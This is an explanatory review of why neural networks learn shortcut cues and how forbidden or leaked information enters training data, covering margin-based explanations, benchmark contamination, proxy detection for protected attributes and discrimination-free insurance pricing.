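Trained networks often rely on cues that an optimal predictor would not need. In the image dataset Waterbirds, a model has to decide whether each photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. The bird's body is enough to tell them apart, but most waterbirds in the training images appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background also predicts the answer. The background is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training but that the designers did not want the system to rely on. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a network trained on these images in the usual way was right only 70.8% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

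### Earlier explanations

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) traces one name for the problem, "Clever Hans behaviour", to a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans was reading the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

Many explanations in machine learning attribute shortcut learning to the data. In these explanations, the shortcut carries information about the label during training that the legitimate feature lacks, and so has value of information, but it loses that information when the system is in use. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) still defines shortcut learning this way. This doesn't explain Waterbirds, where the background adds no information about the label once the model has identified the bird.

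Another explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn how the class averages differ, then how pairs of features vary together, and only later more complicated statistics. It also cautions that networks may actually favour frequent patterns, which are often simple in natural data. Puli and colleagues object that simplicity bias describes only the start of training and does not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later.

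### How large margins favour a shortcut

To rule out simplicity as the cause, Puli and colleagues studied a task in which the shortcut and the real cue are equally simple. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has 300 inputs:

- the first is the shortcut, which is +10 or −10 and has the same sign as the label in 90% of training examples;
- the second is the label itself, so the real cue is perfect;
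- the other 298 are random noise.

In one experiment, a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. It classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than guessing. After 50,000 passes through the data, it was still no better than chance. The training loss was about a billionth, so the optimisation had not got stuck.

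The explanation lies in the loss function. If the model gives an example the score f(x), the margin is m = y·f(x), which is positive when the classification is right and grows with the model's confidence. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, therefore keeps enlarging the margins even after the model gets every training example right. In a linear model, the weights end up pointing in the same direction as the max-margin solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. According to *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), researchers have extended this result to a class of deep networks.

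A small example shows why this favours the shortcut. Suppose the inputs are the shortcut, the real cue and a smudge that appears on some images. The examples below all have the label +1. The examples labelled −1 are the same but with every sign reversed.

| Example | Shortcut | Real cue | Smudge | Margin using the real cue only | Margin of the max-margin solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: ordinary | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
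| Training: ordinary, smudged | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2.9 |
| Training: exception, smudged | −10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| New: exception, no smudge | −10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |

A model that uses only the real cue needs a weight of 1 on it, so its squared weights add up to 1. The max-margin solution has weights of about 0.095 on the shortcut, 0.048 on the real cue and 0.190 on the smudge, and their squares add up to only 0.048. Because the shortcut is large, a small weight on it is enough to classify the ordinary examples. The weight on the smudge corrects the one exception in the training data, but the model misclassifies a new exception that has no smudge.

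The shortcut's size and the presence of the smudge both matter. If the shortcut were +1 or −1 instead of +10 or −10, the weights on the shortcut and the real cue would be 0.49 and 0.51, and the model would barely get the new exception right. Without the smudge, the model could classify both ordinary examples and exceptions correctly only by using the real cue.

In the experiment, the 298 noise inputs do the work of the smudge. Weights that match the noise in one exception raise its margin by an amount proportional to 298, but change the margin of an unrelated example by an amount proportional to only about 17, the square root of 298. The model can therefore memorise the exceptions without misclassifying the rest. Puli and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the shortcut then contributes more to the score than the real cue, if three conditions hold:

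- exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training data;
- there are enough noise inputs for the number of exceptions;
- the shortcut is large enough.

Such a model does worse than chance on new examples where the shortcut doesn't match the label. In the experiment, it was right on about 30% of these test examples, compared with about 90% of those where the shortcut did match.

*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) had already shown that a max-margin classifier must rely partly on the shortcut when fitting the exceptions alone takes much smaller weights than fitting all the data. That analysis covered models with more parameters than examples. The newer proof shows that the problem can also arise with fewer parameters than examples, where few people would question ordinary training.

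### A loss that evens out the margins

A model that uses only a perfect real cue gives every example the same margin. In the table, no other weights give the three training examples equal positive margins. Puli and colleagues proved that this is true of their linear task whenever there are more examples than inputs. They therefore propose losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. One of them, which other researchers had introduced for a different reason, is

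log(1 + e^(−m)) + λ·f(x)²,

where λ sets the strength of the added term. If λ is 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.2 and rises beyond it. A model that leans on the shortcut overshoots on the ordinary examples, so spreading its margins unevenly now raises the loss.

They tested four such losses on Waterbirds and two other datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the model has to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In CivilComments, it has to recognise toxic comments and the shortcut is the mention of certain demographic groups. The table gives accuracy on the group where the model does worst, averaged over two runs, using the best of the four losses in each case.

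| Dataset | Usual loss, settings chosen with shortcut labels | Best new loss, same | Usual loss, settings chosen without shortcut labels | Best new loss, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 80.5% | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 82.8% | 57.5% | 76.7% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 69.9% | 60.7% | 67.8% |

These losses contain no term for the background or gender, so a designer can use them without knowing what the shortcut is. They reduce reliance on the shortcut but don't end it, since the models still misclassify about a fifth or more of the group on which they do worst. They also suit only tasks in which a permitted feature determines the label. If a forbidden trait would improve the predictions, as genetic risk would for a life insurer, evening out the margins does not remove the reason to use it.

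### Predictive cues and available cues

The factor of 10 in the linear task represents a cue's availability, which is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses this term and distinguishes availability from predictivity, which is how often the cue indicates the right label.

To vary the two separately, they generated data with a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often. They mixed both cues into 100 inputs. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, which can represent a larger range of values or the same information repeated in several places. In other experiments, they made the core cue harder to extract by passing it through extra layers of a random network. They then measured how much more each trained model relied on the shortcut than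 the statistically optimal classifier did. They needed this comparison because the two cues were correlated, and even the optimal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent.

When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive than the other cue. In tests with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified by a factor of 64, deeper networks were more biased towards the shortcut than shallower ones. Networks with nonlinear units were also more biased than linear ones.

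The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues, and made the circle larger. The image network ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. In the Waterbirds dataset, they kept the bird 99% predictive and made the background more predictive in steps. Accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background fell much more than an optimal classifier's would have. The network became more accurate on these images when they enlarged the bird or removed patches or colour from the background.

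They also derived a rule for how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their total input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let a be a cue's amplification and μ the distance of each class's average from the boundary between the classes, in standard deviations. The network is biased towards the more available cue when that cue's a·μ is larger. μ is 1.28 for a cue that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the network favours the less predictive cue if it is amplified more than about 1.24 times as much as the other. The derivation depends on several approximations, so the exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the effect.

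This matters when race has to be kept out of a model, because many columns of the data may carry traces of it. Repetition makes a cue easier for a network to pick up, so the network may rely on race more than its predictive value justifies.

### How an early shortcut can block the real feature

Neither account follows a nonlinear network through training step by step. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) does this for one task. Every input is +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither of these inputs predicts the label on its own, so the network has to combine them. A third input is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

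The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each unit's output is multiplied by a further weight. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, and each batch contains new examples. The proof divides training into three phases.

1. **The signs line up.** Some units start with a weight on the shortcut that pushes the answer the wrong way. Training soon corrects this.
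2. **The shortcut grows exponentially.** Each step increases the weight on the shortcut in proportion to its current size. The weights that represent XOR also compound, but from a boost that is smaller by the square root of the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs, the shortcut's advantage is a factor of about 100. By the end of this phase the network's answers almost always copy the shortcut.
3. **The shortcut suppresses XOR.** Cross-entropy gives each example an influence of 1/(1 + e^m) on the next adjustment. Once the shortcut gives ordinary examples a margin of 5, for instance, each has less than 1% of its maximum influence. The exceptions have nearly full influence but are too rare to make up for this. The units also become less able to represent XOR, because a unit can do so only if the first two inputs sometimes determine whether it switches on. When its weight on the shortcut is very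 large, the shortcut determines this almost every time.

As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. This happens even with roughly enough examples to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. The result shows how an early preference for a simple cue can delay learning a better one, which is what Puli and colleagues found missing from simplicity bias.

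Suppression in the third phase requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. The proof also covers only two-layer networks with inputs of +1 or −1 and one shortcut competing with one real feature.

If the share of exceptions, λ, stays fixed, the shortcut stops growing when its margin reaches about log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for 10% exceptions and 4.6 for 1%. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a simplified version with one unit, in which XOR then grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ)·log((1 − λ)/λ). This rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%, about four times slower. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough share of exceptions, several units began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, while others kept the shortcut.

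Earlier experiments in *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) found a similar pattern. Even when the shortcut matched the real feature in 99% of examples, a network with unlimited fresh data eventually learned the real feature perfectly. The two studies agree if the suppression is a delay whose length depends on how rare the exceptions are. In practice, training often stops or runs out of data before the delay ends.

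### What raises or lowers reliance

Qiu and colleagues found that strengthening the correlation made little difference to how long the network took to learn the real feature until the correlation passed a threshold, after which the time rose sharply. Even shortcuts almost as complex as the real feature slowed learning.

The 2024 survey notes that models also tend to use a shortcut when the legitimate feature is noisier than the shortcut. The shortcut may well have value of information then, and an optimal predictor would use it too. For example, if a photograph of a bird is blurred, the background can help identify the bird. A sharper photograph would reduce both the optimal and the unnecessary reliance on the background.

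*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan et al., 2020) found that enlarging a model well beyond the size needed to fit the training data could improve its average accuracy while increasing its errors on minority groups. A large model can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions. Discarding some of the majority examples reduced minority errors, but giving the minority more weight did not. A model doesn't have to be oversized to rely on a shortcut, as the linear task shows.

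The accounts seem to conflict most over linear models. Hermann and colleagues proved that a linear network has no bias towards available cues, but the model that failed so badly in Puli and colleagues' experiment was linear. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, help reconcile these results. They measured reliance by placing the object from one image on the background of another, such as a truck on a boat's blue background, and checking whether the output still tracked the label of the image that supplied the background. They proved that ordinary linear regression with enough data has no such reliance on average.

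Linear regression minimises squared error. For labels of +1 and −1, this error is (1 − m)², where m is the margin. It is lowest when every margin equals 1, so it already discourages the uneven margins that cross-entropy allows. The data in Hermann and colleagues' analysis also contained no noise inputs that a model could use to memorise exceptions. Linearity alone therefore doesn't protect against shortcuts, and the loss and the other inputs also matter.

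Bombari and Mondelli found that reliance on a shortcut appears once the training objective includes a penalty on large weights, which is commonly used to prevent overfitting. Like margin maximisation, this penalty favours a large shortcut because a small weight on it is enough. Under conditions that include plentiful data, the penalty that gives the best accuracy on data like the training data also makes the model rely on the shortcut, and a slightly stronger penalty would increase that reliance. Very large models with random hidden units behave as if they had such a penalty even when nobody adds one.

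Training settings can considerably change how much a model relies on shortcuts. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links large learning rates (bigger adjustments at each step) to less such reliance. Puli and colleagues suggest that large learning rates make training unstable enough to stop margins from growing without limit.

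A preference for simple cues helps when the legitimate feature is the simpler one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) studied CLIP, a family of models trained on images and text, and found that fine-tuned models with a stronger simplicity bias did better on images unlike their training data.

### What a designer can predict before training

If a designer knows of a possible shortcut, its size, its repetition across inputs and the rarity of exceptions all indicate whether a network will be prone to use it. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, go further and predict how much data it takes for a network to switch from one cue to another. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length is

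L + N·c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, N the number of examples, and c the average number of bits needed to correct the model's prediction for each example. Suppose that a shortcut model takes 100 bits and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a model based on the real feature takes 1,100 bits and needs none. The shortcut gives the shorter description until there are 2,000 examples.

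The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits with added misleading colours and watermarks. With more data, the networks switched from using colour to using the digit's shape. When the watermarks held extra information about the label, still more data made the networks switch from shape to the watermarks, which took more examples to learn. Across the configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Collecting more data therefore helps only while the permitted feature is the best predictor available, and it can increase the use of a forbidden cue that adds information about the label.

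To make these predictions, Marty and colleagues had to know the cues beforehand, because they trained models on copies of the data in which they had shuffled every cue but one. For language models, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) proposes training a small model briefly and noting which examples it learns to predict well. These examples probably contain an easy cue, but the method does not identify the cue or show whether it is forbidden.

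Only testing can show how much a particular network relies on a shortcut. In experiments by Puli and colleagues, changing the learning rate and the penalty on weights altered accuracy on CelebA's worst group by more than 20 percentage points, with the same data and the same loss. A test on more data from the same source can miss this reliance, because the shortcut works there too. The test has to include enough cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

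## Finding the routes by which forbidden data enters

Much forbidden data is in the dataset before training starts, so a designer can look for it there. It may be in a column filled in after the event being predicted, in copies of the test cases, in a proxy for forbidden information, or in image details that people cannot see. Each of these needs a different check.

### Records of later events

*Medical Data Mining* (Rosset, Perlich and colleagues, 2009) gives the main rule against leakage for a model that must make its prediction at a certain moment. Each training example may contain only what people knew at the same moment in that earlier case, unchanged by later updates. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) develops a general method that combines careful data management with what it calls a learn-predict separation.

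The ban on later updates is hard to follow because many databases overwrite old values. At IBM, Rosset and colleagues wanted to predict which companies would buy a product, and added text from the companies' websites to their data. They had only the current sites, not the versions from before the purchases. A model would have used the word "Websphere", an IBM product, to predict that a company would buy it, although companies probably added the word after buying. The team deleted the obvious words by hand but acknowledged that subtler traces could remain.

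*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital patient who arrives with abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock, and dies after a cardiac arrest some days later. On the first day, the record says only "unspecified abdominal pain". After the stay ends, staff finalise the diagnostic codes used for billing, so the finished record also lists the shock and the cardiac arrest. A model trained on finished records therefore predicts death partly from events that doctors would not yet know about.

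To measure the effect, they trained models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using records of 422,534 admissions. The best model had an AUC of 0.976. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its AUC was higher than those of published models that also used many other kinds of data from the same records. The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.

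Deleting the codes that obviously reveal the outcome would not have solved the problem, because one model also relied on the code for a superficial injury to the cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors may document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code would indicate survival.

Ramadan and colleagues then reviewed 100 studies that had built prediction models from this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an event during the same hospital stay, 37 used codes from that stay, even though the documentation of both databases warns against it. A flag that marks a condition as "present on admission" does not help, because staff assign it after the codes. They recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance, then checking when the record system stored each value.

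A column can contain only information available at the time of prediction and still be illegitimate. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. If the patient is already taking the drugs when the model makes its prediction, no information comes from the future, but the prediction is trivial because a doctor has already diagnosed the condition. Deciding which columns are legitimate therefore requires knowing the subject as well as the dates.

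### Test cases in the training data

A test set is a group of cases that the designer keeps out of training to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. The estimate is too high if information from the test set has influenced the model, which can happen even when no test case is in the training set.

Suppose a dataset has 20 people, a yes-or-no label and 1,000 yes-or-no columns, and every entry is a coin flip. About 21 of the columns will match the label for at least 15 of the 20 people by luck. If a researcher selects these columns first and then sets some people aside as a test set, the columns will also match, on average, at least 75% of the test labels. A model that uses them looks accurate although there is nothing to learn. If the researcher sets the test cases aside first and selects columns using only the others, accuracy on the test set falls to about 50%.

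Kapoor and Narayanan classify the ways a test can go wrong. The table lists those where the training and test data are not properly separated, with a check for each.

| Mistake | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No test set | The researcher tests the model on the cases it learned from | Set test cases aside before any other step |
| Joint preparation | The researcher fills in missing values using all the data | Work out the replacement values from training cases only |
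| Joint selection of columns | The coin-flip example | Select columns using training cases only |
| Duplicates | The same case is in both sets | Search for copies before splitting the data |
| Related cases | One patient's tissue samples are in both sets | Split by patient instead of by sample |
| Wrong order in time | The model learns from later cases and predicts earlier ones | Split by date |

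A 2023 survey found 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had identified leakage in a total of 294 papers. The latest count on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, from May 2024, is 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 papers. These figures cover every kind of leakage, including the use of data columns that the model should not have had. They are minimum counts because most of the reviewers read the papers but not the code. They can't be used to estimate how common leakage is across all machine-learning research, because the survey looked for reviews that had found errors. The share of papers affected in individual reviews ranged from 11 of 58 in software engineering to 156 of 171 in law.

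Leakage can also change the conclusion of a comparison. In research on predicting civil wars, four papers claimed that complex models were far more accurate than logistic regression, an older method that converts a weighted sum of the features into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in all four. One paper filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two others reused a dataset prepared this way, and the fourth included proxies for the outcome. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected these errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

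The leaks had affected both kinds of model, but they must have helped the complex models more, because the gap between the two kinds disappeared. None of the errors was visible in the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers answer 21 questions about possible leaks when they publish a model, although others can verify the answers only if the code and data are available.

Language models are harder to check because developers train them on huge amounts of public text, which may include published tests. Researchers call this contamination. For example, developers have widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from open-source projects, to compare coding models. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its repair satisfies tests it cannot see. The original repairs are public, so the training data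 may include them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives evidence that training data included some of these problems and repairs. OpenAI used its GPT-5 model to question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact repair for one problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another repair word for word. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the problem's description and repair, including the line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for leaks and then reviewed the published examples by hand.

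Contamination also seems to have affected scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that this parameter might have been added in a later version of the software.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Some tests reject any repair that does not use a particular function name, even if the description never mentions it. A good programmer who has not seen the original repair may fail such a problem.

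The best reported score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training, though it did not estimate how many points came from this exposure. It stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. When it applied its questioning method to that test, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

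Questioning a model in this way can show that it has seen a test but can't rule this out, because a model may benefit from text that it can't recite. Before training, a developer can search the training data for the test problems and their answers. Some tests include a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters that lets developers find and remove any file that contains it. Preventing an agent from finding a published repair online while it takes the test requires different measures.

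### Proxies among the permitted columns

A lender that deletes race from its data may still hold postcodes, surnames and occupations that reveal it. Researchers call this redundant encoding because the remaining columns also contain the deleted information.

Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, proposes a test for single columns:

1. Divide the column's values into regions, for example ten groups with equal numbers of people.
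2. Calculate the share of people in each region who belong to the protected group.
3. Compare the highest of these shares with the threshold T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and the values in a region must be at least B times as common among members as among non-members. If B is 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that is half the population, 83% for one that is a fifth, and 37% for one that is 3%.

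The designer has to choose B and the size of the regions. Small regions can reveal small concentrations of a group but produce more false alarms. Lenders seldom know applicants' race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates pull each region's share towards the average, so Sharma lowers the threshold to compensate.

The test looks at the most revealing region because average measures can miss it. In one of Sharma's simulations, members of the group were concentrated in one part of a column's range. The column's correlation with membership was only 0.02, although the highest share was 91%. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another on average, had a similar problem in American census data. By this measure, birth in the United States was a stronger proxy for being Asian or Pacific Islander than birth in China, India or Vietnam.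 Few people in the data come from any one of these countries, so each has little effect on the average. Sharma's test flagged the three Asian countries.

A designer can correct a column that fails the test instead of deleting it. Sharma's method uses a second model to calculate a correction for each person from the other columns, then adds it to that person's value. The second model is trained to reduce the highest share while changing the values as little as possible, and it needs data on group membership only during training.

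In simulations, every column that had failed the test passed after this adjustment. When the column was a strong predictor of the outcome, the adjusted version kept between 68% and 90% of the original's improvement in AUC. Sharma also tried the method on Californian census data, where the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Education failed the test for people recorded as "some other race", with B set at only 3. Deleting education reduced the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One type of adjustment kept between 51% and 89% of the AUC lost by deletion, and stronger corrections kept less.

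Columns can each pass this test and still reveal the trait together. Suppose a company's women work mornings at its northern site and evenings at its southern site, while its men do the reverse, and these four groups are of equal size. Half the people at each site are women, and so are half the people on each shift, but the site and shift together reveal everyone's sex. Sharma's simulated data includes two columns that each pass the test but are jointly related to the protected group.

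To check for combinations of columns that reveal the protected attribute, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* trains a classifier to predict the attribute from all the permitted columns and uses its AUC to measure the strength of the proxies. The classifier should be at least as flexible as the model the designer plans to train. In the example of the two sites, a classifier that only adds up weighted columns would have an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance, while one that can model interactions between columns would have an AUC of 1. A high AUC shows that the permitted columns reveal the protected attribute, but not that the final model will use that information.

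### Information that people cannot see

Two later studies support the finding of Gichoya and colleagues that a model can recognise a patient's race from a medical image.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared an existing model, CheXzero, with three radiologists who each had more than ten years' experience. CheXzero is a foundation model, which means that its developers trained it on broad data so that it could serve many tasks. It was trained on chest X-rays and text, without disease labels or explicit information about race. Yang and colleagues left the model unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its internal representation, the set of numbers into which it converts each image. They also asked the radiologists to judge the sex, age and race of the same patients from 480 X-rays.

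The classifier's AUC was 0.92 for identifying women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists identified sex fairly well, age much less well, and race barely better than chance. The comparison favours the classifier, because it was trained on labelled examples while the radiologists had no practice at the task. Even so, the results show that a designer cannot rule out this route by asking experts what they see in an image.

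*Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* (Khara, Trivedi and colleagues, 2024) helps explain how a model can come to encode race. A model trained to distinguish Black from White women by their mammograms was right 86.7% of the time. The researchers also trained models to grade breast density, which affects cancer risk, then replaced only the last layer of each and trained the new layer to predict race. These models were right 73% to 76% of the time, while always guessing the larger group would have been right about 58% of the time.

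One of the density models was trained only on images of Black women and another only on images of White women. Neither could have learned that race was a useful cue, because race did not vary in its training data. Both still encoded race at least as strongly as the model trained on both groups. Features that are useful for measuring density apparently also carry some information about race. Khara and colleagues also found similar accuracy in grading density across racial groups and concluded that their model does not use race. Whether a disease model relies on race has to be tested after training.

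Before training a system on images, recordings or text, developers should train a separate model to predict the forbidden trait from the raw input. If that model succeeds, the input contains information about the trait, even if nobody can identify what reveals it.

Ordinary tables can also contain hidden traces of where their data came from. In a 2008 competition to detect breast cancer, Rosset and colleagues found that patients' identification numbers predicted the disease. Of the 254 patients with the lowest numbers, 36% had cancer, compared with less than 2% of the others. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to increase the number of cancer cases, so a patient's number indicated which source their data came from.

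Deleting information can also leave a trace. In another competition that year, entrants had to identify patients with pneumonia, so the organisers removed every pneumonia code from the records. Some records then described a medical condition but had no codes left. These had to be pneumonia cases, because pneumonia had been the only diagnosis. According to Rosset and colleagues, this trace alone gave an AUC of about 0.84, higher than the second-place entry's 0.83. Their winning entry scored 0.88, and they could reach the same score without deliberately including the trace, because their feature-construction software had apparently picked it up.

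Rosset and colleagues recommend exploring the data with few assumptions before building a model, then investigating any result that is much better than expected. In the pneumonia data, treating the number of diagnostic codes as categories instead of a quantity raised one model's AUC from 0.80 to 0.88. Such a small change should not have helped so much, and it did only because the model could now give "no codes" its own weight.

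### Whether extra data can do harm

A doubtful column can improve a model's score without improving its predictions of the outcome that matters, because the score measures how well the model predicts the recorded label, which may be only a stand-in for that outcome. A designer may still want to keep the column, on the grounds that a model can ignore whatever does not help. Stanford HAI's *How Bias Hides in ‘Kitchen Sink’ Approaches to Data* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Julian Nyarko's summary of this attitude: "It can't hurt, right?" Good's theorem seems to support it, but the theorem shows only that free information never lowers the best achievable score on the recorded label.

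*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that extra columns of data can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the records contain only a proxy for it. For example, American judges often use risk scores to decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. The scores are meant to predict future crime, but the records show only future arrests, which also depend on how heavily the police patrol an area.

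Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because fewer offences produce the same record there. They are therefore less likely to offend in future but more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests gives them a higher risk score if it can see where they live. The arrest record is a common effect of behaviour and policing, like the alarm that a burglar or an earthquake can set off.

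Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe this with linear equations in which every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so predicting the average for everyone gives an average squared error of 1. The following errors are for the case where neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and every other link in the equations has a strength of 0.4, the value in their simulation.

| What the model sees | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting behaviour |
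|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding neighbourhood improves predictions of the recorded label, so the model will learn to use it. But the resulting model is worse at predicting behaviour than giving everyone the same score.

They also proved more generally that leaving out a column improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in all the other columns, that column is positively related to the recorded label but negatively related to the true outcome, or the reverse. This version of the result assumes that the model's prediction is linear in the omitted column. If the recorded label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the columns, more information helps, as the usual view holds.

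The condition is difficult to check because it involves an outcome that nobody has recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used data on 25,918 felony arrests from an American county, but they had to simulate who would really commit another offence. The model without location did better when they assumed that, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend, and worse when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right.

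A case from health care has a better measure of the true outcome. Some American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and choose them with models that predict future medical costs. White patients tend to incur higher costs than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict future costs, one on 150 predictors and the other on the 128 that remained after they removed past costs and demographic information such as race. Whatever the number of places available, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. The data was a synthetic version of real records, which other researchers had released in that form to protect patients' privacy.

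This gives a designer a reason to leave out some proxies even if accuracy is the only concern. It doesn't apply to every forbidden column, since some would also improve predictions of the true outcome. When measuring the true outcome for everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a small sample. The sample may be too small to train a model on, but it can show whether a doubtful column helps or harms.

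## Deleting the forbidden field or averaging out its effect

When a rule forbids using an attribute, designers usually delete that column and train on everything else, an approach called unawareness. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, surveyed the tools that American courts commonly use to predict defendants' behaviour and found that all of them leave out race. But the remaining columns may still contain proxies, and a model will rely on them when they improve its predictions. Another procedure keeps the attribute during training and averages out its effect afterwards. Neither procedure adds a prohibition to the training objective, but they can give very different results.

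### Three prices

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, define three prices that an insurer could charge. Let x stand for a customer's permitted characteristics, d for the protected attribute and Y for the customer's claims. The best-estimate price is the expected claims given both:

μ(x, d) = E[Y | x, d].

This is the most accurate price, but it treats people differently because of d. The unawareness price uses x alone:

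μ(x) = E[Y | x] = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x),

where the sum runs over the possible values of d. The insurer's program does not have to calculate this sum. Any accurate model of claims given x will arrive at the same number, because the two sides are equal by the rules of probability. The sum shows what that number contains, which is the best-estimate price for each value of d, weighted by how likely that value is for someone with characteristics x. The more x reveals about d, the closer the price comes to what the insurer would have charged if it had known d.

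The discrimination-free price replaces those weights with fixed ones:

h*(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P*(d).

The weights P*(d) are the same for every customer, whatever their x, so x no longer acts as a proxy for d in the price. The simplest weight for each value of d is the share of all customers who have that value.

Suppose x and d are each 0 or 1, and expected claims are 100 + 20x + 100d. Half of the customers have x = 1. Among them, 80% have d = 1, compared with 20% of customers with x = 0.

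| Price | x = 0 | x = 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate for d = 0 | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Best estimate for d = 1 | 200 | 220 | 20 |
| d deleted | 120 | 200 | 80 |
| d averaged out with equal weights | 150 | 170 | 20 |

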